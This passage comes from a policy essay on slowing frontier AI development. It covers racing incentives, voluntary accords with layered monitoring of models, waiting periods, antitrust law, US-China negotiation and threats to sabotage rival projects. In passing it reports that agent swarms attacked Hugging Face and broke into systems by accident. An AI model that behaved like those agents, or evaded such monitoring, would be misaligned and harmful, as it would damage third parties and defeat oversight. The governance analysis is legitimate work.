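| Geoengineering | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Weakening | No |
| Frontier AI | Fairly | No | No | Weak | Some, without lasting harm |

The small number of experts is the factor that most favors holding back AI, because few people are critical to frontier models. Drago sees an opportunity in their scarcity, which is so great that Meta reportedly offered one of them a billion dollars, was refused, and raised its offer by half. If a few hundred researchers refused to work on superintelligence, they could slow it down considerably. But anyone who considers refusing knows that a colleague may take the money. An AI researcher who builds the most capable model so far gets rich, whereas a biologist who tried to clone a person would probably end their own career.

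Berg's group could stop the experiments because its members were about to do them. Most signatories of the 2023 pause letter, by contrast, had no say over what the leading laboratories trained next. In January 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar, partly in tribute to the biologists, and agreed on 23 principles, none of which was a request to stop an experiment.

Public funding gave governments their simplest way to control research. At first, NIH could enforce its guidelines without inspectors because universities needed its grants. Leading AI companies pay for their own research, so a funding ban like the one of July 2026 would barely affect them. Embryo editing shows that a legal ban can also control research, but Congress would have to pass one, and AI companies have far more to spend on lobbying than fertility researchers did in 2015.

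Maas lists a long development period with no profitable stage among the features that made restraint easier, and this is the feature AI most clearly lacks. A company halfway to a mirror bacterium has some mirror molecules to sell. A company halfway to superintelligence has a product with hundreds of millions of customers, and each improvement brings in money for the next, so stopping would mean giving up far more than any of the biologists did.

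The Mechanize founders have their best argument here, but their own test about substitutes helps them less than they think. Many of the benefits people want from superintelligence, such as new drugs or cheaper software, might come from narrower systems or from models that already exist. If so, banning superintelligence would resemble giving up nuclear power, which many countries did at some expense. But a government that wants superintelligence to stay ahead of a rival has no substitute, because a weaker model won't do that. So the claim that AI can't be stopped is much stronger for states competing for power than for companies selling products.

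The 2025 poll suggests that norms against dangerous AI are stronger among the public than among the people who build it. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo within the field could work as it did in geoengineering, because so many people have already built careers on AI. A forbidden training run is also harder to detect than a forbidden reactor, because it can look like ordinary work.

An accident could lead to a pause in AI development, as the laboratory accidents of 2014 did in gain-of-function research. The AI incidents of July 2026 led to safer tests and several bills, but no pause. Something worse might lead to one, though the public might draw the wrong lesson from it. AI Impacts notes that much of the public took Chernobyl as an argument against having any nuclear reactors, when it was a good argument for building better ones. Biologists stopped work on recombinant DNA and mirror life without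 an accident, but they had little to lose by stopping.

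## Restraint among competing companies and rival states

An AI company that stops alone gives up more than one that stops along with its rivals. Its customers can switch to a rival within days, and since the rivals carry on, the danger hardly shrinks. A company may therefore want everyone to slow down but still refuse to go first.

### Why everyone may race

In an example with invented numbers, two companies compete for a market worth 100, and each decides whether to slow down or race. If they make the same choice, they share the market equally. If only one races, it takes 80 and leaves the other 20. Racing also raises the chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, from 10 per cent if neither races to 25 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. On average, a company can expect to receive its share of the market multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

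| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 15, B gets 60 |
| **A races** | A gets 60, B gets 15 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (60 instead of 45) or races (30 instead of 15). The same is true for B, so both race and get 30 each, although they would have got 45 each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't require anyone to be reckless or badly informed, and here both companies know the risks exactly.

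In this example, a fine of more than 15 for racing makes slowing down the better choice for a company, whatever the other one does. But a company will discount the fine if it expects to escape detection. If inspectors catch only 30 per cent of violations, the fine has to be more than 50.

Verification can work even without a fine if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each promises to slow down for as long as the other does, and the figures in the table are yearly. Over ten years, two companies that keep the promise get 450 each. A company that cheats gets 60 a year until its rival finds out, and 30 a year afterwards because both then race. If the rival finds out after one year, the cheater gets 330 in total. It would have to hide the cheating for more than five years to get more than 450. This reasoning fails if the cheater can win permanently before anybody notices, and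 many people expect the first superintelligence to make that possible.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between teams that can move faster by skimping on safety, and finds that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to take a risk. Inspectors should therefore report whether a rival is following the rule, but reveal as little as possible about how good its models are.

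A company with a large lead loses less by slowing down. Suppose A is so far ahead that it would keep 60 of the market if it slowed down alone, and 70 if both companies raced. Slowing down then gives it 0.75 × 60 = 45, and racing gives it 0.6 × 70 = 42. A should slow down even though B is racing, at least until B gets close.

The table also counts a catastrophe as earning nothing, as if it were a bankruptcy. If each company counts it as a loss of 200, racing is worth 10 and slowing down 25 when the rival is slow. When the rival is fast, racing is worth −50 and slowing down −35. Both companies then prefer to slow down whatever the other does, as they would for any loss above 100. A company's managers would die in a human extinction like everyone else, which gives them a reason to slow down. They may still race because they think the risk is much lower than in the example, or because they think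 a rival's racing will cause the catastrophe whether or not they join in. In the second case, they would lose market share by slowing down without saving anyone.

### Promises by the companies

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories include Amodei and chief scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They wrote that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so their request resembles Carlsmith's idea of building the brakes.

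John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge is useful if each company would slow down once it trusted the others to do the same, but much less useful in the situation in the table, where a company gains by racing even when it trusts its rival to slow down.

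In September, Amodei published his call for slower progress and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, largely because models were helping to build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

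Amodei expects other companies to copy a good example in what he calls a "race to the top". He tells new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This could plausibly spread cheap practices that recruits care about. It is less likely to spread a long delay, which would win a company applicants but also lose it customers. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, pushes others to race faster.

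On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that companies building frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use.
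- A separate team inside the company checks that the controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no legal force and doesn't limit how fast anyone may proceed, though it leaves open the possibility that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

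An auditor under the accord can tell a company's directors that its safeguards are failing, which might have helped OpenAI before July. But the auditor has no duty to inform the company's rivals, so the accord does little about the reason companies race. The accord's main value for pacing is that auditors will already be in place if a later agreement sets a limit for them to check.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, announcing that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. It said it would delay further if necessary. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for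 research on making future models more capable.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick after such a public promise. The audits of computing power that Larsen and Dean propose would be more reliable, and would let competitors trust a company that says it is slowing down.

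### How much time a wait buys

A waiting period delays a company's research by much less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the last. In a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken just under 12 days with the new one, so they lose a little over two days. Over six new models they would lose about two weeks, or about two months if each wait were 60 days.

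The rule has more effect the more AI speeds up research. If each new model made research twice as fast, a 14-day wait would set research back seven days. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor, which is fair in this respect because the wait slows a strong feedback loop but hardly affects a weak one.

The AI Futures Project has modelled the effects on two milestones. One is the full automation of AI research, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The other is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

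| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, while research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
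| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The delays to superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock, and the others from Lifland. The two sets agree well, but they rely on the same model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland's figures for the legal wait are medians from wide ranges, and they generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model.

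The uncertainty in the underlying forecast is larger than any delay in the table. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect the full automation of AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They rely partly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The update's median date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work is July 2027. In *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a variant of the forecasting model reaches the same milestone 19 months later, in February 2029. The main difference is that AI in the variant improves more slowly at judging whether a promising result will be useful in the real world.

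In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's 14 days to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and offering to slow to 85. The offer is a very small step towards preventing an accident, but it is more useful as practice, because Anthropic will find out which research the wait interrupts and how staff try to get around it. The longer legal wait deserves more credit because, if the AI Futures Project is right about July 2027, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would lengthen the remaining time by at least half.

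A law would also have to say when the wait begins. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. For a set number of days afterwards, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, staff could use that version only for safety tests. They could keep training it, because a ban on further training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing and let better algorithms pile up. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter version, in which only models at least nine months old could help with AI research.

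### Competition law

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking the law. American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back devices that reduce air pollution, and the companies settled by promising not to make such agreements. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

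Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the companies' call for an exemption from competition law as a ruse. Their suspicion is understandable, because a few companies that meet to agree when to release their next models could use the same meetings to keep prices high and newcomers out. The carmakers' agreement shows that an industry can benefit itself and harm the public by holding back a technology.

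But the law still allows considerable restraint. A company can slow down by itself, as Anthropic did. Rivals can share methods for testing safety much more freely than they can agree on a date or a limit. They can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and American courts protect such lobbying even if the law would reduce competition. If Congress sets the limit, the companies don't have to agree on anything. Pachocki's common limits on training loss would therefore be much safer legally as a government rule than as a private deal between OpenAI and Anthropic.

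The government can also approve a narrow agreement without passing a comprehensive AI law. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, officials can sponsor agreements between companies for national defence, supervise the meetings and give the companies a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment during the pandemic. An agreement on pacing would stretch this power much further, and someone would probably challenge it in court.

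### The American lead over China

States face the same choice as the companies in the table, but no higher government can fine them. According to Amodei, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

If the United States slows AI development by itself, it can delay new capabilities by no more than the length of its lead before China catches up. Suppose the lead is six months, and American companies drop to half their present speed while Chinese companies advance at the speed the Americans do now. China would catch up in a year. The Americans would make six months' progress in that year, so each new capability would arrive up to six months late. If the Americans dropped to a quarter of their present speed, China would catch up in eight months, and the delay would still reach six months.

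Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. That equals or exceeds his highest estimate of the American lead over China, so his plan needs either a longer lead or Chinese cooperation. This is partly why he wants to keep export controls on chips. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. Some companies train their models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation), and thieves might steal a model's weights. If American companies slowed down, there would be less to copy. Better security also limits copying, and Anthropic gives it as one of the main reasons for its six-week delay.

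### What governments have said

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control and for the United Nations to have a central part in governing it. It also calls for every country to have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, by which China chiefly means American export controls. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, probably based in Shanghai.

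Human control is a good starting point for talks, but neither the initiative nor the proposed organisation would make anyone slow down. China also objects to export controls, while Amodei's plan is for the United States to seek an agreement while "holding the line" on them. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask what they would gain by slowing down if they still could not buy the best chips. They would gain more under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would let members buy chips from one another fairly freely.

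In September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. If American AI agents like those of July accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, officials could use the hotline to explain before China treated it as an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can't confirm that an explanation is true, but it is cheap and requires little trust between the two sides.

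The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. At the meeting, the Secretary-General called for a global system to govern AI (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). In September, when other leaders at the UN spoke of pacing, Singapore proposed a framework convention on AI safety. In a framework convention, countries first agree on general aims and add binding limits later. This worked well for the ozone layer, where countries signed a convention in 1985 and agreed to cut the harmful chemicals two years later, but the 1992 climate convention has been far slower to reduce emissions.

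Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that the coordination among democracies Amodei proposes can't match the scale of the danger he describes. It proposes that the UN General Assembly start a process on verification before the next big advance. It also proposes that a body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition gain authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The General Assembly can give such a body legitimacy but can't force member states to obey it. The Security Council can force them, but the United States and China each have a veto.

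Britain hopes to use a smaller forum, the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could reach further than an agreement among democracies. But G20 commitments aren't legally binding, and the themes announced so far don't include a limit on development. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If other governments take the same view, they could all end up waiting for each other to act.

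### Whether to pause before negotiating

Amodei thinks a full pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The AI Futures Project would start with the pause. Lifland wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing. Meanwhile, the United States would look for ways to slow China down.

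The two sides mainly disagree about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that a year or two would help a lot. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. If Lifland is right, no plausible American lead is long enough and an agreement with China is essential, so even a risky attempt at one is worthwhile. If Amodei is right, the United States could gain most of the benefit by itself, and a complete stop would risk its lead for little gain.

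They also seem to disagree about what China would do. A pause is a convincing signal because it requires a sacrifice, so it could persuade a Chinese government that wanted to slow down but didn't trust the Americans. But a government that mainly wanted to win would use the time to catch up. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows which description fits better, and the leadership may not have decided.

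A pause would also put negotiators under severe time pressure. If American progress stopped completely and China's continued, the American lead would last at most 6 to 12 months. The United States and Russia took about a year to negotiate New START in 2009 and 2010, after decades of counting each other's missiles. An AI treaty would need new verification methods. Negotiators could perhaps agree on a short mutual halt within a few months and work out the rest during it, but each side would have to accept fairly crude checks in the meantime.

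If a government starts with talks but keeps racing while it negotiates, its rival has little reason to believe it. Domestic rules may be a useful middle course. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* allows that it may be good to begin with regulation at home, although the group's own long-term plan puts international coordination first. A legal waiting period would set the United States back a few months at most, and would show China that the American government can restrain its companies, an ability on which any treaty would depend.

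### Sanctions and sabotage

A country that signed an agreement might still break it. The mildest serious response is sanctions, which failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. But North Korea could make plutonium at home, while most countries with AI ambitions have to import chips from a handful of suppliers. Sanctions could therefore work well against a project in a smaller country. They would be weaker against China, which is developing its own chips and can retaliate by restricting exports of rare-earth metals, as it did in 2025. The United States would probably be even harder to sanction effectively.

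*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relied on threats of sabotage instead. It called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They might begin by spying on it, then use cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and finally bomb power plants or data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try. The paper argued that states already had the means to do this, and wanted governments to make the threats clear and build large data centres away from cities.

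MAIM acts like a very large fine in the example with two companies, and like any fine, it depends on detecting the violation in time. A state can watch a rival's large data centre from space, but it can't see a better algorithm running on existing chips, and it might act too late or attack a harmless project. The threat of sabotage also gives each state a reason to hide and scatter its chips, which would make inspections harder. Like bombing under the draft treaty, sabotage might miss copies of the model. An attack on a nuclear power could also start the kind of war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

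Defenders of MAIM can reply that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is safer for them to agree beforehand on what would provoke an attack than to improvise in a crisis. Defenders can also propose inspections as the alternative, since a government that lets inspectors in gives its rivals less reason to bomb. This is a reasonable case for planning and communication, but it doesn't show that the threats would be reliable enough to replace an agreement, especially if the decisive stage of AI research lasts only a few months.

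### Work that moves to less careful builders

A company that slows down alone may let someone worse take the lead. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains Anthropic's position with rough numbers. Suppose its managers think there is about an 80 per cent chance that things go well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60 per cent if another company does. Stopping alone would then be a bad choice, even for people horrified by a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

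The result changes if stopping might persuade others to follow. Suppose a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90 per cent. If Anthropic stops, the chance is 90 per cent if the others join and 60 per cent if they don't, compared with 80 per cent if it continues. It should therefore stop only if it thinks the others are more than two-thirds likely to join. A company that slows down a little risks less and so needs less confidence, which may explain why Anthropic chose six weeks.

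This reasoning is flawed because managers at every company can regard themselves as the careful ones. OpenAI's managers could reason the same way about their own company, and at least one company would be wrong. An outside evaluator who had worked inside several companies would be a better judge of which is safest than any of their chief executives.

When rules cover every company in a country, researchers have little reason to switch companies to avoid them. Some would probably still leave for countries with looser rules. Large clusters of chips are much harder to move, and a government can forbid chip exports to countries that haven't accepted the same limits. Losing a few researchers also matters less if the stricter countries hold most of the world's computing power, as the United States and its allies do for now. The loss of researchers is therefore a stronger objection to one company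 stopping alone than to a rule that covers all companies.

### Control over the exceptions

Any pause would need exceptions. Doctors might want a new model for drug research, an army might claim it needed one to defend its networks, and a developer might urgently need to train a replacement for a faulty model. Whoever grants the exceptions could keep the most capable AI for themselves or their friends. If a government stopped private development but continued its own secret project, a few officials could end up with more power than any company has now.

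Leaving the decisions to the companies has similar dangers. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down, and objects to leaving him so much power. The leading company does benefit if a slowdown keeps its competitors behind it. Trump's proposed board might be more independent of Anthropic, but the president would presumably choose its members, and his allies or donors run several of the companies it would oversee.

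An unrestrained race also concentrates power, perhaps more completely, because the winner would have a superintelligence and nobody else would. That is a good reason not to treat the race as neutral, but it doesn't make any particular pause safe. The details of a pause's exceptions matter more. Under annawang's version of the waiting period, an auditor could release one named model early, but only to deal with a specific incident, and a legislature or standards body would have to confirm or revoke the decision soon afterwards. Publishing each exception would let rivals and voters see who was getting them. Military projects would be the hardest to cover, since governments would want to keep those exceptions secret.

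The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), calls for more openness from AI companies and for more companies and countries to share power during the slowdown. Whether power spreads this way depends partly on the kind of limit regulators set. Smaller companies can catch up with the leaders if the limit is on how capable any model may be, but the leaders keep their advantage if it is on how fast each company may improve.

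A world with more companies at the frontier would be harder for any one of them to dominate. AI development would also be harder to keep slow, because inspectors would have more sites to watch and no company would be far enough ahead to slow down for safety without being overtaken.
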